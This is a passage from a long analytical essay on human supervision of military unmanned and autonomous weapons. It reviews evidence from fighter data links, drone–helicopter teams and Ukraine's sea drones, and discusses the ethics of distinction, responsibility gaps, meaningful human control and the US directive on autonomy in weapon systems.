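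*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), a reply to the 2024 analysis, offers another reason for hope. It re-examined the analysis's 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people one session, no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten told people the correct answers. Teams in those ten studies scored +0.12 relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, compared with −0.17 in the rest, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

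The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. That may help explain why explanations alone have such a poor record of helping people catch errors. None of these studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could account for the gap.

Military supervisors differ in how much feedback they get. A fighter pilot on a training range learns within the hour who shot whom, but an officer who approves strikes from a headquarters may never find out whether a targeted truck was carrying ammunition. If Berger and colleagues are right, the pilot should become a much better partner for a machine than the officer, unless the officer's unit checks what its strikes hit.

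### Twelve thousand sorties with and without a data link

The largest military comparison used only crewed aircraft. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 training sorties to compare F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, the data link that failed on the *Gettysburg*. Engagements ranged from two against two to eight against 16, and a radar aircraft always supported the F-15s. RAND, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005).

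| Enemy aircraft "shot down" per F-15 lost | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

At the daytime rates, shooting down 100 opponents would mean losing about 32 F-15s without the link and 12 with it. The gain was about the same at night.

RAND explains that a controller can read out about three aircraft positions every ten seconds by voice, and each pilot has to turn them into a mental map while listening for the next. Link 16 shows the positions on a screen. Pilots told RAND that the time they saved let them attack sooner and from better positions. The wingman, who would otherwise have flown guard, could attack as well. A pilot could also wait in ambush with his radar off, because the others were sending him aircraft positions.

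So the link let the wingman see what the leader saw and work with fewer instructions, as Nelson's captains did, and the leader didn't use it mainly for closer control. If that carries over to unmanned aircraft, a good link will help most when the machine can act sensibly on the shared picture.

A two-and-a-half-fold gain over so many sorties is hard to dismiss, but the sorties don't show what caused it. Pilots fought differently when they had the link, so the ratio reflects the combined effect of the link and the new tactics. Only one side had the link. RAND had no data on how pilots made decisions during the fights, and it formally interviewed only two pilots, though it discussed the findings with four more. It then scored decision-making at 1.0 with the link and 0.2 without, based on whether pilots knew enough to use the new tactics, so the scores illustrate the explanation but don't test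 it.

John Garstka, who had co-written the 1998 article advocating network-centric warfare, monitored the study for the Pentagon office that commissioned it. His role is a reason for caution about RAND's conclusion that the results validated the theory, but it did not affect the kill ratios, which the Air Force had already collected.

### Helicopters and the drone's camera

Army helicopter crews have worked with unmanned aircraft for about two decades. The drone flies ahead and looks over the hill, so the helicopter can stay out of sight until it is ready to fire. The US Army describes how much the crew controls with five levels of interoperability:

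1. The crew receives the drone's pictures through someone else.
2. The crew receives them directly.
3. The crew steers the camera.
4. The crew also steers the drone.
5. The crew also launches and lands it.

The newest Apache attack helicopters can work at level 4, which lets the crew steer the drone. More control isn't always better, because the two crew members are already busy flying and fighting, and steering the drone takes one of them away from that work. Level 2 gives them most of the warning for much less work.

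In 2006, the U.S. Army set up Task Force ODIN in Iraq to find people planting roadside bombs. It used drones and crewed aircraft to watch the roads and guide attack helicopters. Army officers credited it with helping to kill more than 2,000 insurgents in about a year. That shows the arrangement worked in combat, but nobody can say how many insurgents the helicopters would have found without the drones, and the United States also sent tens of thousands more troops to Iraq in the same period. The count also doesn't show how many of those killed were planting bombs.

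Sharing information between crews can also spread mistakes. On 21 February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for several hours and described the people in them as likely fighters. Analysts watching the same video from Florida had reported seeing children. The Predator crew played this down, and the ground commander ordered an attack. Two Kiowa helicopters fired on the vehicles, killing as many as 23 civilians. The military's investigator blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew and failures at the command posts that should have analysed the information. The helicopter pilots could have done little to correct a description that others had developed over several hours.

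The Army later made such teams permanent, replacing Kiowa scout helicopters with Apaches and Shadow drones in its reconnaissance squadrons. In February 2024 it announced the Shadow's retirement, saying that the war in Ukraine had changed aerial reconnaissance. The Shadow was an old design that needed a lot of ground equipment, so its retirement isn't evidence against teaming. But the Army has not published a controlled comparison, in realistic combat, between a helicopter teamed with a drone and a second helicopter of equal cost.

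### Drone wingmen

Air forces now want jet-powered drones to fly with fighters. The US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft. Of the first two types, General Atomics' began flying in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. A second round is at the concept stage. That stage could end by May 2027, and up to six designs may go forward, according to *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next robot-wingman* (Novelly, 2026).

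Several tests have shown crewed and unmanned jets working together:

- In October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that often stands in for the new ones.
- In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter shared its tracking data, and the Ghost Bat received permission to fire from people aboard a radar aircraft, according to its maker, Boeing.
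- In 2026, a demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base in California linked an F-35 to an MQ-20 for remote command, using a data link that reaches beyond the line of sight and a tablet from the software company Autonodyne, as Singsit (2026), in *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*, reported.

These tests matter to engineers because aircraft must be able to exchange orders to work as a team. The Ghost Bat shot is also a clear example of supervised teaming with a live weapon. But the tests were demonstrations, which succeed if the equipment does what its makers planned. None had a comparison group, and target drones don't jam the link or shoot back.

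Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air power, argues that the combat value of drone wingmen will depend primarily on how well they team with people, rather than on their weapons and sensors. She also warns that directing them could overwhelm pilots (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Trust is another obstacle. The War Zone reports that in an earlier DARPA test, a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger.

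An air force could test Penney's argument by flying the same drone with a good and a poor control interface, then with good and poor sensors, to see which change makes it lose more engagements. The US Air Force still has up to six designs in contention, so it could do this before it chooses one. It should also compare a fighter and its drones with the crewed fighters the same money would buy.

### Ukraine's sea drones

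The most impressive results come from the Black Sea. Ukraine began the war with a tiny navy and scuttled its only frigate in March 2022 to keep the Russians from capturing it. It then built explosive boats, most of them five or six metres long, which people steer by video from hundreds of kilometres away. The operator chooses the target and can turn the boat away until the last moments, which is about as close as supervision can be.

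Ukraine's military intelligence service credits its Magura sea drones with sinking three Russian warships in five weeks in early 2024: the missile corvette *Ivanovets* on 1 February, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* on 14 February and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* on 5 March. It also says that Maguras carrying anti-aircraft missiles shot down a helicopter in December 2024 and a Su-30 fighter in May 2025. Other sea drones damaged the bridge between Russia and Crimea in July 2023.

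Ukraine puts the price of a Magura at roughly $250,000 and the value of the *Ivanovets* at $60 million to $70 million. By those figures, ten boats costing about $2.5 million in total destroyed a ship worth about 25 times as much. But Ukraine publicises its hits far more than its misses, so this example is weak evidence of how much an average attack costs compared with the damage it does, once failed attacks are included.

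#### The link to the boats

The operators depend completely on communications. The horizon blocks direct signals between an antenna half a metre above the waves and a mast 100 metres up on shore once they are more than about 40 kilometres apart. Sevastopol, the Russian fleet's main base in Crimea, is about 300 kilometres from Odesa, so the signal has to go through a satellite or a relay aircraft. Ukraine has relied heavily on Starlink, the satellite network owned by the American company SpaceX.

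According to Elon Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, a group of Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet in September 2022 lost contact near Crimea, where Starlink wasn't switched on, and washed ashore. Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. So the head of a private company, outside Ukraine's chain of command, had an effective veto over the attack. In July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it had gone down along the entire front.

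The kind of onboard guidance Ukraine uses on small aerial drones could steer a boat through a short loss of signal at the end of its run, but it could not easily do everything the operators do. Ukrainian video of the attack on the *Ivanovets* appears to show a later boat heading for the hole an earlier one had made, a task well suited to a human operator with a live link.

#### What else drove the fleet back

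By the spring of 2024, Russia had moved most of its larger ships away from Sevastopol, and Ukraine was exporting grain by sea without Russia's consent. Sea drones contributed to this, but other factors also contributed a lot.

- Missiles did much of the damage. Ukraine sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, with anti-ship missiles in April 2022. In September 2023, cruise missiles hit a submarine and a landing ship in dry dock, then the fleet's headquarters.
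- Turkey closed its straits to the warring navies in February 2022, so Russia couldn't easily replace its losses.
- Western governments supplied intelligence as well as missiles.
- Russian crews were slow to adapt. They left ships at anchor in exposed places and had few weapons suited to stopping a small boat at night.

Satellite images showed Russia moving major ships out of Sevastopol in early October 2023, soon after the missile strikes and four months before sea drones sank the *Ivanovets*. The drones were already part of the threat, since they had attacked the harbour in October 2022 and damaged a landing ship near Novorossiysk in August 2023. Given this timing, they can't have been the only reason Russia moved the ships.

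Ukraine's attacks in the Black Sea are strong evidence that unmanned boats let people do what they couldn't have done without them. Ukraine had no crewed fleet that could have attacked Sevastopol, and sending sailors in small boats would have been close to suicidal. The attacks don't show whether boats under human control do better than boats that choose their own targets, because nobody has run both kinds against the same fleet. An autopilot might be able to hit a bridge, but hitting a moving warship among other vessels is much harder.

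### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks these results by how well they support a conclusion about what teaming or supervision itself contributes.

| Rank | Evidence | What the team was measured against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-AI experiments (Vaccaro and colleagues) | People alone and AI alone | Mostly civilian tasks |
| 2 | Link 16 sorties (RAND) | Similar fighters with voice radio only | No unmanned aircraft |
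| 3 | Ukraine's sea drones | Nothing directly, though Ukraine had no crewed alternative | Missiles and closed straits also explain the outcome |
| 4 | DASH sprints (Henley) | People alone, on speed | Planning only, with no score for the quality of the team's plans |
| 5 | Helicopter teams and drone wingmen | Nothing | Mostly demonstrations and uncontrolled experience |

The sea drones are the best evidence here that unmanned boats can hurt a navy, because they sank real ships belonging to an enemy who was trying to stop them. They rank lower as evidence about human supervision because we can't separate the supervisor's contribution from that of the boat, the missiles or the Russians' mistakes.

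### A trial that would settle it

The pirate mission would make a good test. Three forces would take turns protecting merchant ships from small armed boats in waters that are also full of fishing boats:

- People: crewed patrol boats and helicopters.
- Machines: unmanned craft with checked orders, which nobody can change after launch.
- Team: the same craft with the same orders, plus supervisors who can authorise, correct or stop them.

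Each force would cost the same, including the supervisors' pay and communications. The machines and the team would use identical sensors and identification software, so any difference between them would come from supervision. The hospital-ship scenario lacks this control.

A separate group of officers would play the pirates, with a reward for winning and freedom to jam, use decoys and learn from one run to the next. The organisers would draw lots to decide which force faced which situation. The supervisors would first train for several weeks and find out after each practice run which boats had been hostile. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that untrained supervisors would make the team look worse than it is. No company with a product in the trial would do the scoring.

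The main score would be the share of runs in which every merchant ship survived, with craft lost, time and money reported beside it. The scorers would count unintended engagements separately, so that a force couldn't raise its score by shooting at everything. For an even chance of winning either way, the trial needs enough runs, and a standard formula gives a rough number for each force:

Runs = 7.8 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

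Here p and q are the two success rates the trial has to distinguish. The 7.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of finding one where none exists. Distinguishing 60 per cent from 80 per cent takes about 80 runs for each force. Distinguishing 60 from 70 takes about 350, or just over 1,000 for all three forces. Runs by the same crew tend to be similar, so the organisers would need dozens of crews and some extra runs, but the total would probably still be well below the 12,000 sorties the Air Force flew for Link 16. Most of the runs could take place in a simulator, with enough at sea to check that the simulator was realistic.

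The organisers would have to commit in advance to what counts as success. The claim holds only if the team beats the better of the other two forces, and the organisers should report results separately for runs with a clear link, a jammed link and decoys. The team might win against decoys but lose to the unsupervised craft when the boats attack in large numbers. A navy would then know which missions need a supervisor to succeed and which would need one only for ethical or legal reasons.

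## Whether human supervision makes the use of force more ethical

Even if such a trial showed that a navy's craft protect merchant ships just as well without supervision, the navy might still want supervisors for moral reasons. The law of armed conflict requires distinction (telling fighters from civilians) and proportionality. After a wrongful killing, the victims' families and the public also expect somebody to be held responsible.

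### Telling fighters from civilians

A supervisor improves identification only if they know or notice something the machine doesn't. Brutzman and colleagues consider identification much simpler at sea than on land. That seems right, since a destroyer is easy to tell from a trawler, while a farmer with a rifle can look exactly like an insurgent.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, analysed American operations in Afghanistan and attributed about half of the civilian casualties to mistaken identity in *Redefining Human Control* (2018). People made those errors, so a machine has considerable room to do better.

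Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that target-recognition software isn't affected by hunger, stress or lack of sleep and can significantly reduce misidentification, though he gives no error rates. He expects the largest gains on uncrewed aircraft, which can watch a target for hours before attacking.

Long observation by people has a mixed record. On 29 August 2021 an American drone followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours because its controllers believed the driver was working for Islamic State. He worked for an American aid group. The drone's missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias, because the watchers had interpreted ordinary errands as part of the plot they expected.

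Lewis also compared air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, and told The Guardian that drone strikes were ten times deadlier to civilians than strikes by fighter jets. People controlled both kinds of aircraft, so human control can't explain the difference, though training or the type of mission might.

### Weighing harm against military gain

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) recount a typical dilemma described by an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, which puts any civilians at risk; go in and fight at close range, which puts themselves at risk; or withdraw, which leaves the place to the Taliban. Van Diggelen and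 colleagues think the principles of distinction and proportionality offer little guidance in a case like this.

A supervisor may find a better option than the ones on offer, even though they can't make the weighing exact. When Deptula commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, Iraqi troops deliberately put air-defence weapons next to legally protected sites. He ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive, and they destroyed weapons that he could not lawfully have attacked with ordinary bombs. Software could search a list of munitions for the least harmful one, as Arkin's ethical governor does, but someone would first have to put inert bombs on the list.

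Deptula expects autonomous weapons to extend this kind of precision, but precision protects civilians only if the target is right. Guided weapons hit the school in Minab where someone had aimed them. The supervisors in Kabul thought no children were present, so they saw almost no reason not to attack.

### Lawful orders and an accountable officer

Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School note that sailors deal with moral challenges by relying on their formal qualifications and following orders that comply with the law and the rules of engagement, so they don't have to settle moral philosophy during a battle. The group wants robots to operate under the same kind of orders. They argue that software has no capacity for morality and no legal culpability, so a person who has both must understand the mission well enough to control its outcome.

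The group would also restrict the orders to behaviours and limits that people already trust. Robert McGhee, its senior member, calls it a moral imperative to put some ethical constraints now into every robot that could harm people, without waiting for better AI.

McGhee is surely right about that. An area where a craft may not fire takes little effort to set up, and it will protect a hospital inside it even if no one ever builds a machine that can make moral judgments.

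It is much less clear that lawful orders and an accountable officer are enough to make the use of force more ethical. The group insists that officers keep supervisory control even when direct communication fails. In practice, the officer is then still responsible for the orders but can no longer change them. Lawful orders can also be wrong. A decent commander might refuse to order an air strike on the apartment building even if the rules permitted it.

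### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin's argument begins with how badly people behave in war. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, relies heavily on a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq that the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006:

- About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, meaning that they had needlessly damaged property or had hit or kicked someone.
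- 17 per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.
- 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.
- Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

A robot feels no anger or fear. It doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so it can hold fire when unsure. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors, combine information faster, and avoid the mistake made by the crew of the *Vincennes*, who distorted data to fit a belief. Robots might also report crimes by the soldiers around them. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he adds that armies might have a moral duty to use robots if they came to obey the law better than soldiers do. He compares this to Human Rights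 Watch's view that armies attacking cities have a duty to use precision-guided weapons.

The survey's findings are grim, but they cover beatings and property damage better than killings. If Lewis is right that misidentification causes about half the casualties, being able to wait when unsure may save more lives than not feeling anger. A supervised robot can wait too, because the robot still takes the risk and its supervisor may be hundreds of kilometres away. Arkin compares robots with frightened soldiers, but the question here is whether robots should be supervised.

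Distance doesn't make supervisors reliable, of course. The Predator crew that misdescribed the vehicles in Uruzgan was in no danger.

Obedience is a larger problem for Arkin's argument. He quotes the humanitarian scholar Hugo Slim's list of reasons why people kill civilians, which includes revenge and recklessness, but also ethnic cleansing, punishing a population, and military usefulness. Arkin considers such thinking foreign to artificial intelligence. But leaders often order such killings, and an obedient machine would carry them out even though it felt no hatred.

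Soldiers sometimes refuse to go along with an atrocity. In March 1968, American troops murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and some of the survivors and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. A machine would not do anything similar unless someone had designed it to disobey, and Arkin acknowledges, as one objection to his own proposal, that armies would probably be reluctant to allow that.

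He is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He calls his research "baby-steps" and wants such robots used only in narrow situations, alongside soldiers. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on deploying them. He also holds that a human must always bear responsibility for their use, so his position is closer to the naval group's than their argument over software implies.

### Who answers for a killing nobody chose

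Suppose the pirate-hunting craft loses contact and sinks a fishing boat. Its programmers had warned the navy that it would sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the commander, who ordered an attack on pirates, could not have foreseen this particular mistake. Punishing the craft would be meaningless. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argued in 2007 that nobody can justly be held responsible in such a case. He concluded that these weapons are unethical, because fighting a war justly requires someone who can answer for each death.

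*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) credits Andreas Matthias with coining the term "responsibility gap" for learning machines. Philosophers still disagree about whether such gaps exist, whether they are new and whether they can be solved. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) challenges the claim that such gaps make autonomous weapons wrong in principle.

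One reply is that a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into waters full of fishing boats has taken a risk and is responsible for the result, much as a drunk driver is. Courts hold drunk drivers responsible even though they don't choose their victims.

Blaming the commander works when the risk was unreasonable. If the craft had an excellent record and the commander took every sensible precaution, nobody may be to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that societies already accept this in engineering. They set a tolerable failure rate for a structure such as a bridge, and blame people when it fails more often than that. Sparrow's defenders can answer that a collapsing bridge doesn't select anyone to kill. The two sides probably disagree mainly about how much that difference matters.

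The word "responsibility" also covers several things. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses a classification by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, which makes it easier to see what a supervisor can supply:

| Gap | What is missing | When a supervisor fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame | If the supervisor could have prevented the harm |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to those it affected | If the supervisor chose the target for a reason |
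| Public accountability | Someone who can explain it to the public | If there are records and the armed force releases them |
| Active responsibility | Someone in a position to prevent the harm | If the supervisor has the time, information and power to stop the attack |

Listing a supervisor on the duty roster doesn't meet any of these conditions, and even meeting them doesn't guarantee punishment. After the Kabul strike, investigators could question the people who had watched the car and ordered the attack. The investigators found mistakes but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

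### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite injustice is also possible, in which a supervisor takes the blame for something they could hardly control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person nearest to the technology absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had inferred it from another indicator, which was misleading. In 2009 the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. All 228 people aboard died. News reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus knew that the sensors could ice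 up and had begun to replace them.

Elish's third case was still unresolved when she wrote. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking down, later pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

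Elish accepts that the operators in these cases made mistakes, but she argues that the blame didn't match the control each person had. She found that aviation rules build in this mismatch. Regulators certify an autopilot as working if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after the handover looks like the pilot's fault. The same reasoning could apply to a weapon that gives its supervisor 30 seconds to veto a strike. If the supervisor is busy with another aircraft and a wrongful strike goes ahead, the manufacturer can argue that the supervisor was at fault because the veto button worked.

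The captain of the *Gettysburg* bears some of the blame because he could have held fire, but the Navy had sent him to sea with faulty identification equipment and too little group training.

Supervisors are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was held at fault. The technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and investigators had worked for months before the public heard about the problem. An armed force could similarly withhold judgement on an operator until someone has examined the system's design, its purchase and the operator's training.

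### When the machine gives the orders

All these arguments assume that the person directs the machine. Advocates of teaming often compare such a team to a centaur, with a human head on a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect machines to direct the humans in many future teams, which they compare to the minotaur, with a bull's head on a man's body.

Sparrow and Henschke's reason is that software has advanced faster than robotics. Computers can already rank targets, but robots struggle to clear a building or load a gun in the mud. Amazon's warehouses divide work along these lines, with algorithms telling people what to collect and where to find it. An army might begin with software that advises an infantry squad. Once the advice is usually right, a soldier who ignores it endangers the squad, so the advice becomes, in effect, an order. They would already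 call the team a minotaur if the person in the loop almost never contradicts the machine.

A serious argument for human-machine teams is that they could reduce friendly fire, expose soldiers to less danger and win battles, which matters morally if the cause is just.

One objection to letting machines command soldiers draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as tools. A machine can't show a soldier the respect this requires when it sends him to his death. A second objection draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they live under someone's arbitrary power. A machine can't give its reasons and listen to an answer, so its power looks arbitrary.

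Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders also use soldiers as means to an end, sometimes without explanation, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist. This reply seems to overlook that soldiers consent to obey officers who are themselves subject to military law and to whom they can sometimes object. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with machine command, but they point out that if machines may not tell people what to do, it is hard to see why machines should be allowed to kill them.

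### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into diplomacy in 2013, to exclude supervision that consists of pressing a button. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to human reasons. Tracing requires a responsible person or institution to understand the system.

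A craft that keeps firing after the pirates surrender fails the first condition, even if an officer launched it. The second condition is not met if the officer does not know how the craft classifies boats, even if it behaves perfectly. Neither condition requires a person to direct every movement, so people can leave the steering to software while they control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the classifications that matter morally.

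*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that it is paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then limit them so that people can control them. It proposes that armed forces aim for meaningful human command instead. The term suits missions without a communications link, where an officer can command a craft but not control it. But it would do harm if it let an armed force claim that an officer was in command of an attack they knew very little about.

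Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO have made the most practical attempt to design for this. Their rule requires people to make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as life or privacy. Machines may still carry out a moral decision that someone has already made. A guided torpedo clearly only carries out such a decision. A mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound is harder to classify, as is a vessel that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that there is no sharp boundary between making a moral decision and carrying one out.

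They then divide the work in several ways. Before a surveillance drone launches, a planner can forbid it to fly low over civilians, or a person can take over when civilians appear. They recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance, when there is time to think, and keeping live control for late changes. They would also restrict autonomy to suitable places. For example, the Goalkeeper gun fires automatically at fast missiles over open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

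Eight soldiers tried an early version of a human-robot team in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill through a town after an explosion. Each team was meant to have three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots searching for victims and suspects. The soldiers wanted meaningful control, but not if it meant approving many of the robots' actions. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, and they had trouble telling whether a robot they met was their own.

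At a workshop a week later, one soldier said the team should always put care before speed. Another said that troops who wanted to avoid risk to their own side "might better have stayed at home". The soldiers also noticed that a robot with its camera 70 centimetres above the ground could miss a victim whom a standing person would see.

These findings are useful to designers, but they don't show that the soldiers had control, because people can feel in control of a robot that is misleading them. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose also measuring whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and awareness, and a trial with simulated weapons would need to do that. A treadmill experiment in a laboratory involves little time pressure, which *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns can make military oversight more formal than meaningful.

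### What a check is worth

The Naval Postgraduate School's motto implies that a force can be both ethical and effective. A simple calculation shows when that is true.

Suppose an unchecked attack has a 0.80 chance of hitting its target and a 0.10 chance of being wrongful, for instance by hitting a bus. If a supervisor checks first, some targets escape, and the chances fall to 0.70 and 0.02. Let V be the value of a hit and C the cost of a wrongful attack:

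Without the check: 0.80V − 0.10C

With the check: 0.70V − 0.02C

Over 100 attacks with the check, the force gives up ten hits and avoids eight wrongful attacks. The check is therefore worthwhile if the harm of a wrongful attack is more than 1.25 times the value of a hit.

The probabilities are the same for everyone, but people will disagree about C. Here are three invented values, with a hit worth 1:

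| Who sets the cost | C | Result without the check | Result with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commander who counts only the wasted missile and the lost surprise | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| A commander who expects local people to turn against the force | 3 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| A moralist who counts the civilian deaths in full | 20 | −1.20 | 0.30 |

The first commander skips the check. The second agrees with the moralist that the attack should be checked, but for purely military reasons. The moralist, like anyone who sets C above 8, would rather call off the attack than carry it out unchecked. If C is above 35, even a checked attack does more harm than good.

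Someone concerned only with ethics would not always favour a human check before an attack. Suppose the target is a launcher about to fire at a town, a hit would save 50 people, and a wrongful attack would kill five. Someone who counts all lives equally would consider the wrongful attack a tenth as bad as the hit is good, and would want to fire at once. Many people think killing a civilian is worse than failing to save one, but they would have to think it more than 12.5 times worse for the check to be worthwhile.

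Whether supervision is justified depends as much on how well the supervisor checks as on the values assigned to hits and wrongful attacks. If a hurried supervisor cuts the chance of a wrongful attack only to 0.08 and still loses ten hits in 100, supervision is justified only if a wrongful attack is at least five times as bad as a hit is good. A commander could therefore use poor supervision as an argument for abolishing supervision altogether.

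Some people would reject any such calculation because it lets others accept the deaths of the bus passengers, who gain nothing from the target's destruction. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He still finds such targeting wrong because it fails to show the enemy the respect owed to human beings. On that view, no value of C would make autonomous targeting acceptable.

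*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual reply that insisting on human control might preserve moral purity while permitting greater harm. A commander also can't avoid the trade-off by refusing to calculate it, because how long they spend checking a target affects how many buses get hit. But the objection does limit the calculation's role. It can help a commander choose between two lawful ways of attacking a launcher, but it can't justify attacking the bus on purpose, however valuable the result.

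The calculation also leaves out any effect the weapons have on whether a war starts. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists, among the main arguments against autonomous weapons, that they make wars more likely. Supervision doesn't resolve this objection, because a government that sends supervised machines also keeps its own people out of danger.

### What wrongful attacks cost a force

Whether real commanders resemble the two in the table depends on how much civilian deaths damage the side that causes them. Arkin mentions My Lai, which hurt public support for the Vietnam War and the morale of American troops. The damage from a single scandal is hard to measure, but several researchers have studied the effects of civilian deaths by comparing districts or villages.

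In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Luke Condra and colleagues matched Afghan districts with similar histories of violence. They found that a typical incident in which international forces killed or injured civilians led to about six additional violent incidents in an average district over the next six weeks. In Iraq, Condra and Jacob Shapiro found in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) that insurgent violence rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. If each additional incident sets the force back by even a fraction of what a hit gains, C could easily exceed 1.25.

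Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it hadn't. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to the others. The shelling may have frightened people into submission or driven the fighters elsewhere.

These studies cover insurgencies, where a force fights among the people whose help it wants. They offer little evidence about a battle between fleets, where a wrongful attack might instead bring a neutral country into the war or, as in the hospital-ship mission, get every unmanned system grounded. The Naval Postgraduate School's motto fits the evidence from Afghanistan fairly well, but a Russian artillery commander could have read the Chechen figures and concluded that checking targets was a waste of time. He would have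 needed a moral argument to see why he was wrong.

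## Who sets and enforces the rules for supervised weapons

A commander who sees no military reason to check a target may still check it because a rule requires it. Armed forces write most of these rules themselves. The main American one is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which defines the three categories of weapon. It applies only within the department, which can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

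### What the American directive requires

Designers must build each weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it adds some firmer requirements:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator.
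- Trained operators must be able to see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off.
- Lawyers must review any plan to buy or modify the weapon.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

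### Which weapons skip the senior review

Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review, although they still need testing and a legal review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed craft against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment) as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned craft, again only against materiel.
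- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

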